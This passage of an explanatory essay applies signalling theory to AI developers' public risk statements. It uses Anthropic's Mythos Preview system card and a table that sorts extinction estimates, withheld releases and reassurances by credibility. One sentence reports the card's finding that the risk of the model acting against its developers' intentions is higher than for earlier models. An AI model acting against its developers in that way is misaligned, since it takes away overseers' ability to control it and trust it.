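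Some insider claims are easier to check. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, said that senior employees tend to be more worried than junior ones. Coxon said that executives sound calmer in the press than in private. An anonymous staff survey could test both claims. If Coxon is right, the companies' public warnings understate what their leaders believe, the reverse of what the marketing theory predicts.

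### What to look for in each kind of statement

Readers can also compare what a developer says about different hazards. In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic gave the risk of hacking as its reason for withholding the model, and called the risk that the model would help produce known chemical or biological weapons "very low but not negligible". But Anthropic was offering its partners protection against hacking, and that kind of commercial interest makes a ranking of hazards less credible.

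Anthropic also wrote in the card that catastrophic risks "remain low". Like other reassurances, this is credible only to a reader who mainly suspects the company of exaggerating danger. Anthropic added that the risk from the model acting against its developers' intentions was higher than for earlier models, though still very low. That admission is more credible to a reader who suspects the company of playing down danger.

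| Kind of statement | Example from 2026 | Model that fits | Fact to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction percentage | Hubinger's "more than 10%" | Cheap talk from a sender whose bias is uncertain | Whether informed people with nothing to sell give similar figures |
| Withheld release | Mythos Preview, GPT-6.1 Astra | Costly signal | What the developer would have lost by withholding a safe model, after counting publicity and private sales |
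| Published findings | Software flaws that maintainers have fixed | Verifiable disclosure, and signal jamming if the effort is hidden | How many findings the developer left out, who chose the ones to check, and how hard the testers worked |
| Hazard ranking | Hacking ahead of biological weapons | Comparative cheap talk | Which hazard the developer earns most from |
| Reassurance | "Catastrophic risks remain low" | Cheap talk, or lying costs if the law punishes false statements | Whether the developer gains more from calm or from alarm, and what it would pay if the statement proved false |
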